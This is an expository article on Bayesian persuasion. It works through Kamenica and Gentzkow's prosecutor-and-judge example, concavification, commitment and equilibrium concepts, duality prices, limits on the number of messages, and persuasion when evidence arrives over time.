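# The optimal signal in Bayesian persuasion, and whether a sender can reach it when evidence takes time

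## The persuasion problem and the ideas needed to state it

Bayesian persuasion is the part of information economics that studies how one party, the sender ("she"), can influence the decision of another, the receiver ("he"), by choosing what evidence he will see. She can only arrange what he learns, and he knows why she arranged it that way. She cannot pay him or change what he wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow set out the standard model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), with advertising, courts, lobbying, financial disclosure and political campaigns in mind. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had earlier used very similar mathematics to study repeated games in which one player knows something the other does not.

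The central finding is that a sender can gain even when the receiver reasons perfectly and knows the sender's motive. This result assumes, generously, that evidence arrives at once and at no cost to anyone, and that the sender does exactly what she announced. Many later papers drop one of these assumptions and work out what the sender can still get.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a criminal trial. The defendant is either guilty or innocent, and these are the two *states* of the world. Neither the prosecutor (the sender) nor the judge (the receiver) knows the state. Before seeing any evidence, both assign guilt a probability of 0.3, which is their *prior*. The judge then convicts or acquits, and gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

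Let μ be the probability the judge assigns to guilt when he decides. Convicting earns him μ on average and acquitting earns him 1 − μ, so he convicts when μ is above 0.5 and is indifferent at exactly 0.5, his *threshold belief*. For now, we assume he convicts when indifferent.

The prosecutor chooses an *experiment*, also called a signal, which is a rule giving the probability of each observable result in each state. Decisions about whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness are all choices of experiment, because each affects how likely the court is to see a given result if the defendant is guilty and if he is innocent.

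Suppose there are two possible results, g (pointing to guilt) and i (pointing to innocence). The whole investigation then comes down to two numbers, P(g | guilty) and P(g | innocent). When the judge sees g, Bayes' rule gives his *posterior*, his probability of guilt after the evidence:

μ(g) = 0.3 × P(g | guilty) ÷ [0.3 × P(g | guilty) + 0.7 × P(g | innocent)]

The term in brackets is the overall probability of seeing g.

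If the prosecutor produces no evidence, or runs a test that comes out g equally often in both states, the posterior stays at 0.3 and the judge always acquits. If she runs a test that fully reveals the state, with P(g | guilty) = 1 and P(g | innocent) = 0, the posterior becomes 1 or 0. The judge then convicts exactly when the defendant is guilty, which is 30% of the time.

She can do twice as well with a worse test. Let it always flag the guilty, and let it also flag the innocent with probability 3/7. The overall chance of a flag is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the posterior after a flag is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, just enough to convict. Only innocent defendants escape the flag, so without one the posterior is 0. Out of a hundred defendants:

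| | Flagged (judge convicts) | Not flagged (judge acquits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge knows that seventy of the hundred defendants are innocent, yet he convicts sixty of the hundred without making any error of reasoning. The prosecutor cannot get more than sixty convictions, because the judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. At least half of those he convicts must therefore be guilty, and only thirty of the hundred are. This 60% conviction rate is the *static optimum* of the example. In general, one finds the static optimum from the concave envelope, which is the smallest concave function of the receiver's belief that is nowhere below the sender's payoff.

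The judge gains nothing from the evidence. His verdict is right in 30 + 40 = 70 cases out of a hundred, and he would also be right in 70 if he acquitted everyone without hearing it. His *rent*, meaning what he expects to gain from the evidence over acting on the prior alone, is therefore zero, compared with 0.3 under the fully revealing test. A zero rent does no harm when listening takes no time or effort, but it becomes the main obstacle to persuasion when listening does.

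### What Bayes' rule permits

In each of the three cases, the judge's possible posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior of 0.3. With no evidence, the posterior is always 0.3. Full disclosure gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, and the 3/7 test gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this property *Bayes plausibility*. It holds because the probability of g times the posterior after g is the probability that the defendant is guilty and the result is g. The same holds for i. The sum of the two products is the probability that he is guilty, which is the prior.

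Probability theorists call this rule the law of iterated expectations. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* emphasizes that the rule covers size as well as direction, so a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. Under the 3/7 test, the judge's belief falls by 0.3 with probability 0.4 and rises by 0.2 with probability 0.6. Both products are 0.12, so the prosecutor cannot make the judge more suspicious on average. She gains because he convicts once his belief reaches 0.5. A modest rise is enough to win her a conviction, while a fall to 0 leaves her no worse off because he would have acquitted anyway.

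Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the converse, which is more useful. Bayes plausibility is the only restriction, so for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is an experiment that produces it. In that experiment, the probability of a result in a given state is the posterior probability of the state after that result, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the prior probability of the state. The 3/7 probability of flagging an innocent defendant comes from 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7. The prosecutor can therefore choose which Bayes-plausible beliefs she wants to produce, and then design the tests.

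All of this holds whether the evidence arrives at once or in instalments. At each step, the judge's belief must equal the average of the beliefs he may hold at the next step.

### Two kinds of commitment

The prosecutor in this example has two powers that are easy to confuse. *Commitment to reporting* means that she cannot misstate or hide the result of an experiment. *Commitment to future experiments* means that she can bind herself now to the experiments she will run later.

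Courts and regulators help only with reporting. In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a prosecutor bent on convictions would hand over the unfavourable evidence even without a rule. But if she could not commit to truthful reporting at all, she would announce g whatever the tests had found, the judge would learn nothing from the announcement, and he would always acquit.

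There are many intermediate cases between a sender who must report everything truthfully and one who can invent results freely. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) separates the usual assumption into three parts: the receiver knows which experiment the sender chose, he sees all the results, and she cannot fabricate any. Here, commitment to reporting means the second and third together. The first is a background condition, because a judge who does not know how often a test flags innocent people cannot tell how strongly a flag indicates guilt.

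Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who honestly reports one public experiment but may then run others in private and show only the results that suit her. Their main example is a drug company that must register some trials in advance and can conduct more after approval. A legal duty to report results does not by itself prevent selective disclosure. They cite a 2020 count by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre in which only about 41% of 4,209 trials met the one-year deadline for submitting results.

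When evidence is instant, the prosecutor needs no court or regulator to enforce a commitment to future experiments. She publicly picks an experiment and its result arrives before the judge can act, so she has no later evidence to promise. She also has no reason to test further. After a posterior of 0, no further test can change the judge's mind, and at 0.5 he already convicts, so more testing could only lose her the case. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2023), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, attribute the sender's commitment power in the standard model to this absence of friction.

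If the investigation takes months and the judge can rule on any day, the prosecutor still runs today's test in front of him and reports it honestly, but she can only promise to run next month's. She may prefer to stop as soon as his belief reaches 0.5, and a judge who foresees this may rule immediately instead of waiting. Che and colleagues describe her as able to commit only to the current instant's experiment. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, call what she has lost "intertemporal commitment". It is separate from honesty, since she can lose it and still report every result truthfully, and a sender with instant evidence can still lie.

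### Equilibrium and Markov perfect equilibrium

A sender who cannot commit to her future actions will do whatever suits her when the time comes, and the receiver has to anticipate this. An *equilibrium* is a pair of plans, one for each side, such that neither side would gain by changing its own plan while the other's stays fixed. In a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, this holds from every point the interaction could reach, including points it never does reach, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out. In the one-shot trial, this means that the judge takes his best action at whatever posterior he arrives at, and the prosecutor picks her experiment knowing that he will.

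Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, so the judge convicts at 0.5. This assumption is harmless here. If the judge acquitted at 0.5, the prosecutor could aim for a posterior of 0.51 and win 0.3 ÷ 0.51, or 58.8%, of cases; aiming for 0.501 would win her 59.9%, close to the 60% she wins under the assumption. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, show that with finitely many states and actions, the sender gets the same payoff in every equilibrium if each action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best one at some belief. Conviction and acquittal both meet this condition.

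In the paper's example of a failure, the judge can convict with a sentence of either life imprisonment or death. He is indifferent between the two sentences at every belief, but the prosecutor prefers an acquittal to an execution. With a prior probability of guilt of 0.25, her payoff is 0.5 if he breaks ties in her favor and 0 if he breaks them against her. More evidence does not help her, because it cannot make him prefer one sentence to the other.

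Interactions that unfold over time tend to have many subgame-perfect equilibria, because each side can make its behaviour depend on any detail of the past. *Markov perfect equilibrium* rules many of these out. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define it as a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the parts of the past that still affect payoffs. When all evidence is public, as in the model of Che and colleagues, behaviour can depend only on the current belief. A judge at 0.4 must act the same way whether his belief rose from 0.3 or fell from 0.6, and whether or not the prosecutor has just broken a promise. He therefore cannot punish a broken promise by refusing to listen, and she keeps producing evidence only if that is her best choice at the current belief.

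Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction partly by arguing that it picks out the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality. They also quote Ariel Rubinstein's objection that a player who assumes his opponent follows a fixed plan must keep assuming it even after the opponent has done something else for seventeen rounds, which is an odd sort of simplicity. They reply that Rubinstein is describing players who are unsure of each other's preferences, which calls for a different version of the concept. The objection still has some force for slow persuasion, where a judge may stay patient because of a steady expectation that the prosecutor will get back to work.

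### Reaching the 60%, and in what sense

Which frictions, then, leave the 60% within reach? "Within reach" can mean several things, and the literature contains results of each kind.

The sender may attain the static optimum exactly. Koh and colleagues study a sender who can release as much evidence as she likes at any moment. They report that every outcome that is best for her with intertemporal commitment can also occur in equilibrium without it.

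The prosecutor may instead get close to the optimum without reaching it. If the judge bears a cost for his time, he will not sit through an investigation that leaves his belief at 0.5, because he gains nothing from it. The prosecutor must aim higher, and a target of 0.52 wins her a conviction in 57.7% of cases. Che and colleagues show that the target can fall towards 0.5 as the cost of evidence goes to zero, so the shortfall shrinks to zero in the limit but remains at every positive cost.

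Alternatively, the sender may be able to reach the optimum but not be guaranteed to, because the same model has other Markov perfect equilibria. In the trial, as costs vanish, some of these leave the prosecutor close to the 30% conviction rate she would get from full disclosure, and in another the judge never listens and she gets no convictions.

It also matters whether a theorem applies to one equilibrium or to all of them. Arieli and Stewart give conditions under which a sender who can hide results has *some* equilibrium that yields the full static payoff. Dai and colleagues use a closely related model with a stricter notion of equilibrium, and give conditions under which *every* equilibrium falls short of that payoff. When dealings are repeated, the sender may recover part of what she lost. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, finds that continued interaction partially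 restores commitment to reporting even when the players never observe their payoffs along the way.

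## How concavification finds the sender's best signal

We found the prosecutor's limit of sixty convictions by counting guilty defendants, which works because there are only two verdicts and she always wants the same one. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a method for any finite number of states and any payoffs. They search for posteriors instead of searching for an experiment directly, and find the answer from the shape of a graph.

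### From experiments to posteriors

The judge's verdict depends on his posterior and on nothing else about the evidence. Two experiments that produce the same posteriors equally often therefore earn the prosecutor the same. Let v(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and takes his best action, with ties going her way. This is her *indirect payoff*. If she also cares about the state, v(μ) averages over the states using μ, because she sees the same evidence as he does and holds the same belief. An experiment that produces posterior μₛ with probability τₛ is then worth the average of v over its posteriors:

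value = Σₛ τₛ v(μₛ)

Bayes plausibility lets the sender choose any posteriors that average to the prior μ₀. In symbols, the experiment that produces them gives result s in state ω with probability

P(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) × τₛ ÷ μ₀(ω)

For each state, these probabilities add up to 1 because the posteriors average to the prior. The overall probability of s is τₛ, so by Bayes' rule the posterior probability of ω after s is μₛ(ω), as she wanted. Renault (2018) gives the same short proof in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. The result is called the *splitting lemma* in the theory of repeated games.

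The sender's problem is now to maximise the average of v over all sets of posteriors that average to μ₀.

### The envelope

In the trial, v is a step function, equal to 0 when the judge's belief is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher. An experiment with two possible posteriors gives two points on the graph of v, one at each posterior. The experiment's value is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining these points, because the same weights average both the beliefs and the payoffs.

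Full disclosure corresponds to the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which has height 0.3 at the prior of 0.3. The test that flags 3/7 of the innocent corresponds to the steeper line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), which has height 0.6 at the same prior.

An experiment with more posteriors averages more points of the graph. All possible averages fill the *convex hull* of the graph, the smallest convex region containing it. The sender can attain any payoff equal to a height of the hull directly above the prior, and the greatest such height is her best payoff.

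The top edge of the hull is the concave envelope of v, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v. It is concave because an average of two attainable points is attainable. It is the smallest because any concave function that is nowhere below v is also nowhere below the line segments joining points on the graph of v. The static optimum is therefore the height of the envelope at the prior. The tie-breaking rule puts the point (0.5, 1) on the graph, so some experiment reaches this height exactly.

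For the trial, the envelope equals 2μ when the prior μ is at most 0.5, and 1 when it is higher. Its height at each prior is the largest share of cases the prosecutor can win. She can win 20% of cases at a prior of 0.1 and 90% at a prior of 0.45. At priors of 0.5 or more, she wins every case without producing evidence.

### When persuasion helps

The sender gains from persuasion exactly when the envelope is higher than v at the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that needs no graph. Persuasion helps if the receiver strictly prefers his default action at the prior and there is some belief that the sender, if she held it privately, would rather share than let the receiver act on the prior. If there is no belief she would share, persuasion cannot help.

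The trial shows why. The prosecutor would share a belief of 0.5. She can produce it occasionally and balance it with a belief just below the prior, say 0.29, at which the judge acquits as he would at the prior. The belief of 0.5 then arises with probability 0.01 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8%, and each time it does, she wins a conviction she would not have won otherwise. With finitely many actions, the receiver is indifferent only at exceptional priors, so the second condition almost always holds.

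She can do better by moving the lower belief further down, since a larger fall lets the upper belief occur more often. With a lower belief of 0.2 she wins 33.3% of cases, with 0.1 she wins 50%, and with 0 she wins 60%. As before, moving the upper belief above 0.5 only reduces the share of cases she wins.

### Certainty, indifference and the receiver's rent

Under the optimal test, the judge is therefore certain that the defendant is innocent when he acquits, and barely willing to convict when he convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both properties.

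For the first, suppose there is an action that the sender likes least in every state. If an optimal experiment ever leads the receiver to take it, he must be certain that it is the right action. Otherwise she could sometimes reveal a state in which he would do something else. She would gain in those cases and lose nothing in the rest. In the trial, whenever a guilty defendant would go free, she could reveal the defendant's guilt and gain a conviction without losing any others.

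For the second, take an optimal posterior that rules out no state. If the receiver has finitely many actions, he must be indifferent between two of them at that posterior, except in rare cases where the sender is exactly indifferent about what he does. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after a flag, the prosecutor could flag a few more innocent defendants and the judge would still convict.

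The judge's zero rent follows from these two properties. After a flag he is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and without a flag he acquits. Acquittal is therefore a best action at every posterior he can reach, so he does no better with the evidence than he would by ignoring it. The same argument applies to any receiver who has two actions and faces a sender who always wants the action the receiver would not take by default.

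Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge left indifferent at 0.5 would benefit from even a little extra information of his own. If he can gather some, the prosecutor no longer knows exactly what he will do at each belief. As a result, v loses its sharp step, and she may no longer want to leave him indifferent. The envelope method still works with the new v.

### Problems in which the sender reveals more

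A receiver with more than two actions can keep a rent. *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) gives an example with two states and four actions, here labelled A to D. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 0, 5 |
| B | −1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| C | 1, 4 | −1, 3 |
| D | 0, 5 | 2, 0 |

Let p be the receiver's probability of state 1. As p rises, the receiver switches from A to B at 1/4, to C at 1/2 and to D at 3/4. The sender's indirect payoff rises from 0 to a peak of 1/2 at p = 1/4, falls back to 0 at p = 1/2, and then repeats this shape, so its graph looks like the letter M. The envelope joins the two peaks with a flat line at height 1/2.

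At a prior of 1/2, the sender gets 0 if she reveals nothing. She also gets 0 if she reveals everything, because the receiver then takes A in state 2 and D in state 1, and both actions give her 0. Her best experiment produces posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often and gives her 1/2. One of its two results occurs with probability 1/4 in state 1 and 3/4 in state 2, and the other occurs otherwise.

The receiver is indifferent between two actions at each posterior, as the general result requires, but he still gains. His expected payoff is 3.75 with the evidence and 3.5 without it, so his rent is 0.25. The argument for a zero rent fails because no single action is best at both posteriors. B is a best action at 1/4, but at 3/4 it earns him only 3.25. Unlike the judge, this receiver would accept a small listening cost.

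When the receiver's action varies smoothly with his belief, the sender may prefer to reveal everything or nothing. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a politician chooses a policy between 0 and 1, and his ideal is the socially best policy, ω. The lobbyist's ideal is αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed position above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far her ideal responds to the facts. Each side loses the square of the distance between the chosen policy and its ideal, so the politician chooses m, his expected value of ω.

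Multiplying out the lobbyist's loss leaves several terms whose averages are the same under every experiment, plus one that she can influence:

(2α − 1) × m²

Evidence spreads m out, which raises the average of m². If α is above 1/2, the m² term in the lobbyist's payoff is convex in m, so she does best to reveal everything. If α is below 1/2, the term is concave and she should fund no study. Suppose ω is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The average of m² is then 0.09 without evidence and 0.3 with full disclosure. Full disclosure therefore raises the lobbyist's expected payoff by about 0.105 if α = 0.75, and lowers it by the same amount if α = 0.25.

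The fixed position ω\* has no effect on her choice. A lobbyist who wants far more than the public interest requires still reveals everything, as long as her ideal policy responds strongly enough to the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that industry-funded studies often seem slanted, whereas this lobbyist would commission a fully revealing study or none. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, lobbyists may be unable to commit to honest results, or real payoffs differ from the example's, but the example gives no way to determine which explanation is right.

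### The same envelope in repeated games

Forges chose her M-shaped example to match a game of the kind Aumann and Maschler studied in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Two players with opposed interests play the same game repeatedly, and only the first knows which of several possible games it is. Whenever he uses his knowledge, his moves reveal some of it. Let u(p) be the most he can guarantee himself per round if his moves reveal nothing and his opponent's belief is p.

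Only the long-run average payoff counts, so the informed player's first few moves don't affect his payoff and can serve as signals. He can use them to split the opponent's belief into any posteriors that average to p, and then reveal nothing more. This guarantees him the concave envelope of u at p. In one of Renault's examples, with two equally likely games, he opens with a given move with probability 3/4 in the first game and 1/4 in the second, and then repeats whichever move he opened with forever. The opponent's belief that they are playing the first game moves to 3/4 or 1/4. The informed player averages 1 per round, whereas neither hiding everything nor revealing everything can guarantee him more than 0.

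In the repeated game, the harder half of the theorem is showing that the informed player cannot get more than this in the long run, though he sometimes can in a short game. In Forges's matching game at even odds, a single round is worth 1 to him, twice the long-run value of 1/2, because he can use what he knows without the opponent exploiting it in a later round. In the persuasion problem, the upper limit follows directly from the picture of the hull.

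Forges also disputes Kamenica and Gentzkow's remark that Aumann and Maschler's equilibrium concept implicitly allows for commitment. Aumann and Maschler's problem has the same concave envelope as the sender's, but it doesn't assume commitment. The informed player already knows the state when he picks each move, so his plan must give him no reason to act as if the state were different. A sender who commits to an experiment before anyone knows the state doesn't face this requirement.

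### Many states, and checking an answer with prices

A belief over n states has n − 1 free coordinates, so with two states it is a single number and v is a curve. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the graph is easy to draw only for two or three states. Searching a grid of beliefs is not much easier, because a grid with steps of one percentage point has 101 beliefs for two states and more than four trillion for ten.

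*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes persuasion problems as difficult to solve in general unless there are few states, and cites earlier work on their complexity. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) notes that linear programming can solve several standard versions, but that complications such as multiple receivers make the problem computationally hard.

The linear program works because the sender can merge all results that lead the receiver to the same action into one recommendation to take it. He will still follow it, because an action that is best at each of several beliefs is also best at their average. She therefore only has to choose the probability of recommending each action in each state, subject to the receiver wanting to comply. Both this condition and her payoff are linear in these probabilities. With ten states and three actions, there are only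 thirty unknowns. But if a state is a combination of fifty yes-or-no facts, there are more than a quadrillion states, and so too many unknowns even to list.

Solving a linear program also gives little insight into why an experiment is optimal. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, give a way to prove that a proposed experiment is optimal without searching through the alternatives. They assign a price to each state, and the price of a belief is the average of the state prices, weighted by the belief. With two states, the prices of beliefs form a straight line, and with more states they form a plane or *hyperplane*. Suppose every belief's price is at least its payoff v, so that this line or plane lies on or above the graph of v. Then no experiment can earn more than the price of the prior, because the prices of the posteriors average to the price of the prior. This half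 of the result is *weak duality*. An experiment that earns exactly that amount is therefore optimal.

In the trial, the line 2μ rises from 0 at certain innocence to 2 at certain guilt. It is never below the step function, and its height at the prior is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. No experiment can therefore win more than 60% of cases, and the 3/7 test reaches that limit. The line touches the step function only at beliefs 0 and 0.5, so an optimal experiment can produce only those two posteriors, and the prosecutor's best experiment is essentially unique.

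Dworczak and Kolotilin compare the sender to a producer whose raw materials are the states. The prior is her stock of materials, each posterior is a recipe, and a wholesaler offers to buy the materials at prices that make her willing to sell. In the trial, guilt is the scarce material. Each extra percentage point of prior guilt adds two percentage points of convictions, because she can pair each additional guilty defendant with one of the many innocent ones.

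*The Persuasion Duality* (2019), an earlier draft by the same authors, uses prices to test whether full disclosure is optimal. Each state's price is the sender's payoff when the receiver is certain of that state, and full disclosure fails the test if any belief gives the sender a payoff above that belief's price. In the trial, the state prices are 0 and 1. A belief of 0.5 has a price of 0.5 but gives the sender a payoff of 1, so full disclosure fails.

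Prices are most useful when there are too many states to draw a graph. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a seller who decides how much a test drive reveals to a buyer. Suppose the quality of the match between buyer and car is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the buyer buys if he expects at least 0.7. Without information he expects 0.5 and doesn't buy. The seller can design a test drive that shows only whether the match is above 0.4. Matches above 0.4 average 0.7, so 60% of buyers are just willing to buy, and the rest learn that the car doesn't suit them.

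A simpler method is to plot sales against the buyer's expected match. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this kind of graph can be used to tell whether persuasion helps, but that its envelope gives only an upper limit on the payoff. Here, the envelope's height at the prior is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%. Reaching it would require every buyer who walks away to expect a match of exactly 0, and hardly any buyers have such a match.

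A price function shows that no test drive can sell to more than 60% of buyers. Let the price of a match of quality ω be 0 up to 0.4 and (ω − 0.4) ÷ 0.3 above that. This function is convex, so the average price under any belief is at least the price of a certain match of the same average quality. A buyer buys only if that average quality is at least 0.7, so any belief that leads to a sale has an average price of at least 1, which is what the seller earns from the sale. Under the prior, 60% of matches lie above 0.4, where the price rises linearly from 0 to 2 and averages 1, so the overall average price is 0.6. The beliefs a test drive produces must average back to the prior, so their average price is also 0.6, and the probability of a sale can't be higher than that.

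Dworczak and Kolotilin show that when the number of states is finite, prices that match the optimum exactly always exist. With infinitely many states they may not exist, although they do if v changes at a bounded rate. The seller's payoff doesn't meet that condition because it jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.7, but the prices above still prove the result, since weak duality holds without it. Any further constraint on the sender can also have a price, such as a price on time when evidence comes out gradually.

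### A limited number of messages

An unrestricted sender never needs more posteriors than there are actions, because she can merge results that lead to the same action. She also never needs more posteriors than there are states. If she has more, she can shift probability among them while keeping their average at the prior. Her payoff changes in proportion to the shift, so in at least one direction it doesn't fall, and she can keep shifting that way until one posterior has probability zero. *Constrained Information Design* shows that each additional constraint on the experiment raises the limit set by the number of states by at most one.

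In practice, a sender may have fewer messages than this. Credit ratings, hygiene scores and school grades reduce detailed assessments to a few fixed categories. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study a sender who can use at most k messages. Her best payoff is the highest average of v over at most k posteriors that average to the prior, which they call *k-concavification*. With two messages, for example, she considers each straight line through the prior in the space of beliefs, treats its two ends as if they were the only states, and draws the ordinary concave envelope along it. She then picks the line whose envelope is highest at the prior. Aybas and Turkel also adapt the method to cheap talk, where the quasi-concave envelope replaces the concave one.

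The limit makes no difference in the trial, where two messages are enough. Suppose instead that a loan officer wants a credit committee to approve a loan for a borrower who is equally likely to be any of three types, each suited to a different loan. The committee approves a loan only if it is at least 80% sure that the borrower is the matching type. With three grades, the officer can reveal the type, and every borrower gets a loan. She cannot achieve this with two grades, because two of the types would have to make up at least 80% of borrowers, and any two make up only 67%.

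She does best by giving one grade to all borrowers of a single type and to just enough others to bring the committee's confidence in that type down to exactly 80%. This grade covers 0.333 ÷ 0.8, or 41.7%, of borrowers, and the committee rejects the rest. The second grade is worth 41.7 percentage points to her and the third is worth 58.3, so the value of an extra message need not fall as she gets more of them.

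Aybas and Turkel do find a general upper bound on that value. If the sender's lowest possible payoff is set at zero and she has k messages, where k is at least two, one more can add at most 2/(k − 1) of her current payoff. The proof starts from her best experiment with k + 1 messages and merges the two that contribute least to her payoff. Together they contribute at most 2/(k + 1) of the total, and the merged message contributes at least zero, so with k messages she can still get at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of her payoff with k + 1. A third message can therefore at most triple her payoff with two, and an eleventh can add at most about 22% to her payoff with ten.

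## When the static optimum is an upper limit, and when more time can beat it

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate is the highest she can get with an experiment whose result the judge sees. She can't raise it by instead studying the case privately and then arguing it, withholding some documents, or spending heavily on an investigation to show how confident she is.

### Other ways of communicating

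Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this in the web appendix to their paper. Their proof covers any game in which the sender privately sees the result of an experiment and then picks a message, at a cost that may depend on both the message and the result. If every message is free, the game is cheap talk. If false messages are infinitely costly, she can hide facts but not invent them. Michael Spence's model of education also fits, because a degree costs able students less to earn and so signals ability.

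Suppose that in an equilibrium of such a game, the judge convicts after any of three different speeches. We can merge all three into a single recommendation to convict, just as a sender can merge results that lead to the same action, and the judge will still follow it. We can merge the speeches that lead to acquittal in the same way. This leaves an ordinary experiment with two results, which produces each verdict as often in each state as the original game did. A committed sender could have chosen that experiment at the start, without the effort of making the speeches. The original game therefore gives her no more than the envelope's height at the prior.

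### Evidence in stages, followed by one decision

Suppose the prosecutor spreads her evidence over many months. The defendant's guilt does not change, and the judge gives one verdict at the end. Bayes plausibility holds at every stage, so his final belief equals the prior on average, no matter how many stages there are or how later tests depend on earlier results.

Write μ₀ for the prior, μ_T for his belief when he decides, E for an average over everything that might happen, and cav v for the concave envelope of the sender's indirect payoff v. Then

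E[v(μ_T)] ≤ E[cav v(μ_T)] ≤ cav v(E[μ_T]) = cav v(μ₀)

The first inequality holds because the envelope is nowhere below v. The second holds by *Jensen's inequality*, because the envelope is concave and so its average height over several points is at most its height at their average. The judge may also choose the day of his verdict based on what he has heard. His belief always lies between 0 and 1, so by the optional stopping theorem it still averages to the prior on that day.

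Some staged investigations do as well as the static optimum. If the first test moves the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to either 0.4 or 0, it reaches 0.4 with probability 0.75. A second test can then move it from 0.4 to 0.5 with probability 0.8, and 0.75 × 0.8 is 60% again. Other staged investigations do worse because they sometimes push the judge's belief higher than conviction requires. Suppose the first test moves it to 0.6 or 0.2. He convicts at 0.6, which happens a quarter of the time, and from 0.2 she can still bring him to 0.5 with probability 0.4. Her total is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 55%.

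Time can only lower these figures. If a conviction a year from now is worth 5% less to her than one today, a year-long investigation is worth at most 57%. The time and effort the judge spends listening do not help her either, because once spent they do not affect which verdict is better. This assumes that the sender does not value waiting more than a decision. A defence lawyer whose client is out on bail may prefer delay.

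The derivation holds even if the sender hasn't committed to anything, so the static optimum is also an upper limit for a prosecutor who decides each month what to do next.

### A changing state and repeated decisions

*Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2014) studies an advisor who earns a fee every time an investor invests. Market conditions change from period to period, and the investor learns about them only from the advisor. She commits to a rule for what to tell him.

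Suppose, for example, that conditions are either good or bad, and the investor invests when he thinks good conditions are at least as likely as bad. Conditions are good 30% of the time in the long run. Each period, they stay the same with probability 0.8, and otherwise they are redrawn with a 30% chance of being good. If the investor thinks today that conditions are good with probability q and the advisor says nothing, he will think tomorrow that they are good with probability 0.8q + 0.06.

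Let qₙ be the investor's belief at the start of period n, before he hears that period's message, and let π be the long-run distribution of states. If the process starts from π, then

E[payoff in period n] ≤ E[cav v(qₙ)] ≤ cav v(E[qₙ]) = cav v(π)

In any period, the sender can get at most the value of the concave envelope at the receiver's starting belief. By Jensen's inequality, the average of these values over his possible starting beliefs is at most the envelope's value at his average belief. That average belief is the same in every period, because messages cannot shift his belief on average and a process that starts from its long-run distribution stays there. Her limit is therefore 60% in every period, and so also for any weighted average of periods.

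Jain uses this bound for a sender who cannot commit and never sees what the receiver does. The receiver's action then has no effect on what he hears later, so he may as well take the best action given his current belief. Renault and colleagues assume the same behaviour, and note that it fits an advisor who faces many investors or a new one each period.

If the process starts elsewhere, the limit for each period is the envelope at that period's unconditional distribution. If the investor begins certain that conditions are bad, the advisor earns nothing in the first period and at most 12% in the second, but her limit then rises towards 60%. The static optimum at the starting belief therefore does not limit what she can earn later.

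In this example she can reach the limit in every period. She first moves the investor's belief from 0.3 to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and to 0 otherwise. By the next period these beliefs have become 0.46 and 0.06, and she can get him to invest 92% and 12% of the time, respectively. The average is 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 12%, which is again 60%. She loses nothing because his belief never leaves the range from 0 to 0.5, where the envelope is a straight line.

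She does lose something if good and bad conditions tend to alternate. Suppose good conditions follow bad ones 72% of the time but follow good ones only 12% of the time. Good conditions then occur 45% of the time in the long run, and the static optimum is 90%. If she gets the investor to invest 90% of the time in the first period, his belief moves to either 0.5 or 0. By the second period, a belief of 0.5 becomes 0.42, and she can then get him to invest at most 84% of the time. A belief of 0 becomes 0.72, and he invests for certain. But he is then more optimistic than he needs to be, and she can't use that extra optimism to make him invest more often when his belief is 0.42. Her average in the second period is 85.6%.

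*On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (Shaiderman, 2025) proves more generally that when the process starts from its long-run distribution, a committed sender who cares only about the present gets the static optimum, and her best discounted average never rises as she becomes more patient. From other starting points patience can help, as it does when the investor starts out certain that conditions are bad. If the effect of the starting state eventually fades, a very patient sender gets nearly the same payoff from every starting belief.

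### Whether to speak now or later

Whatever the advisor tells the investor today, he still partly knows tomorrow. Her best policy has to balance today's payoff against the value of the beliefs she leaves behind. If W(μ) is her best long-run payoff at belief μ, f(μ) is what the belief becomes by the next period, and δ is the weight she puts on the future, then

W = cav[(1 − δ)v(μ) + δW(f(μ))]

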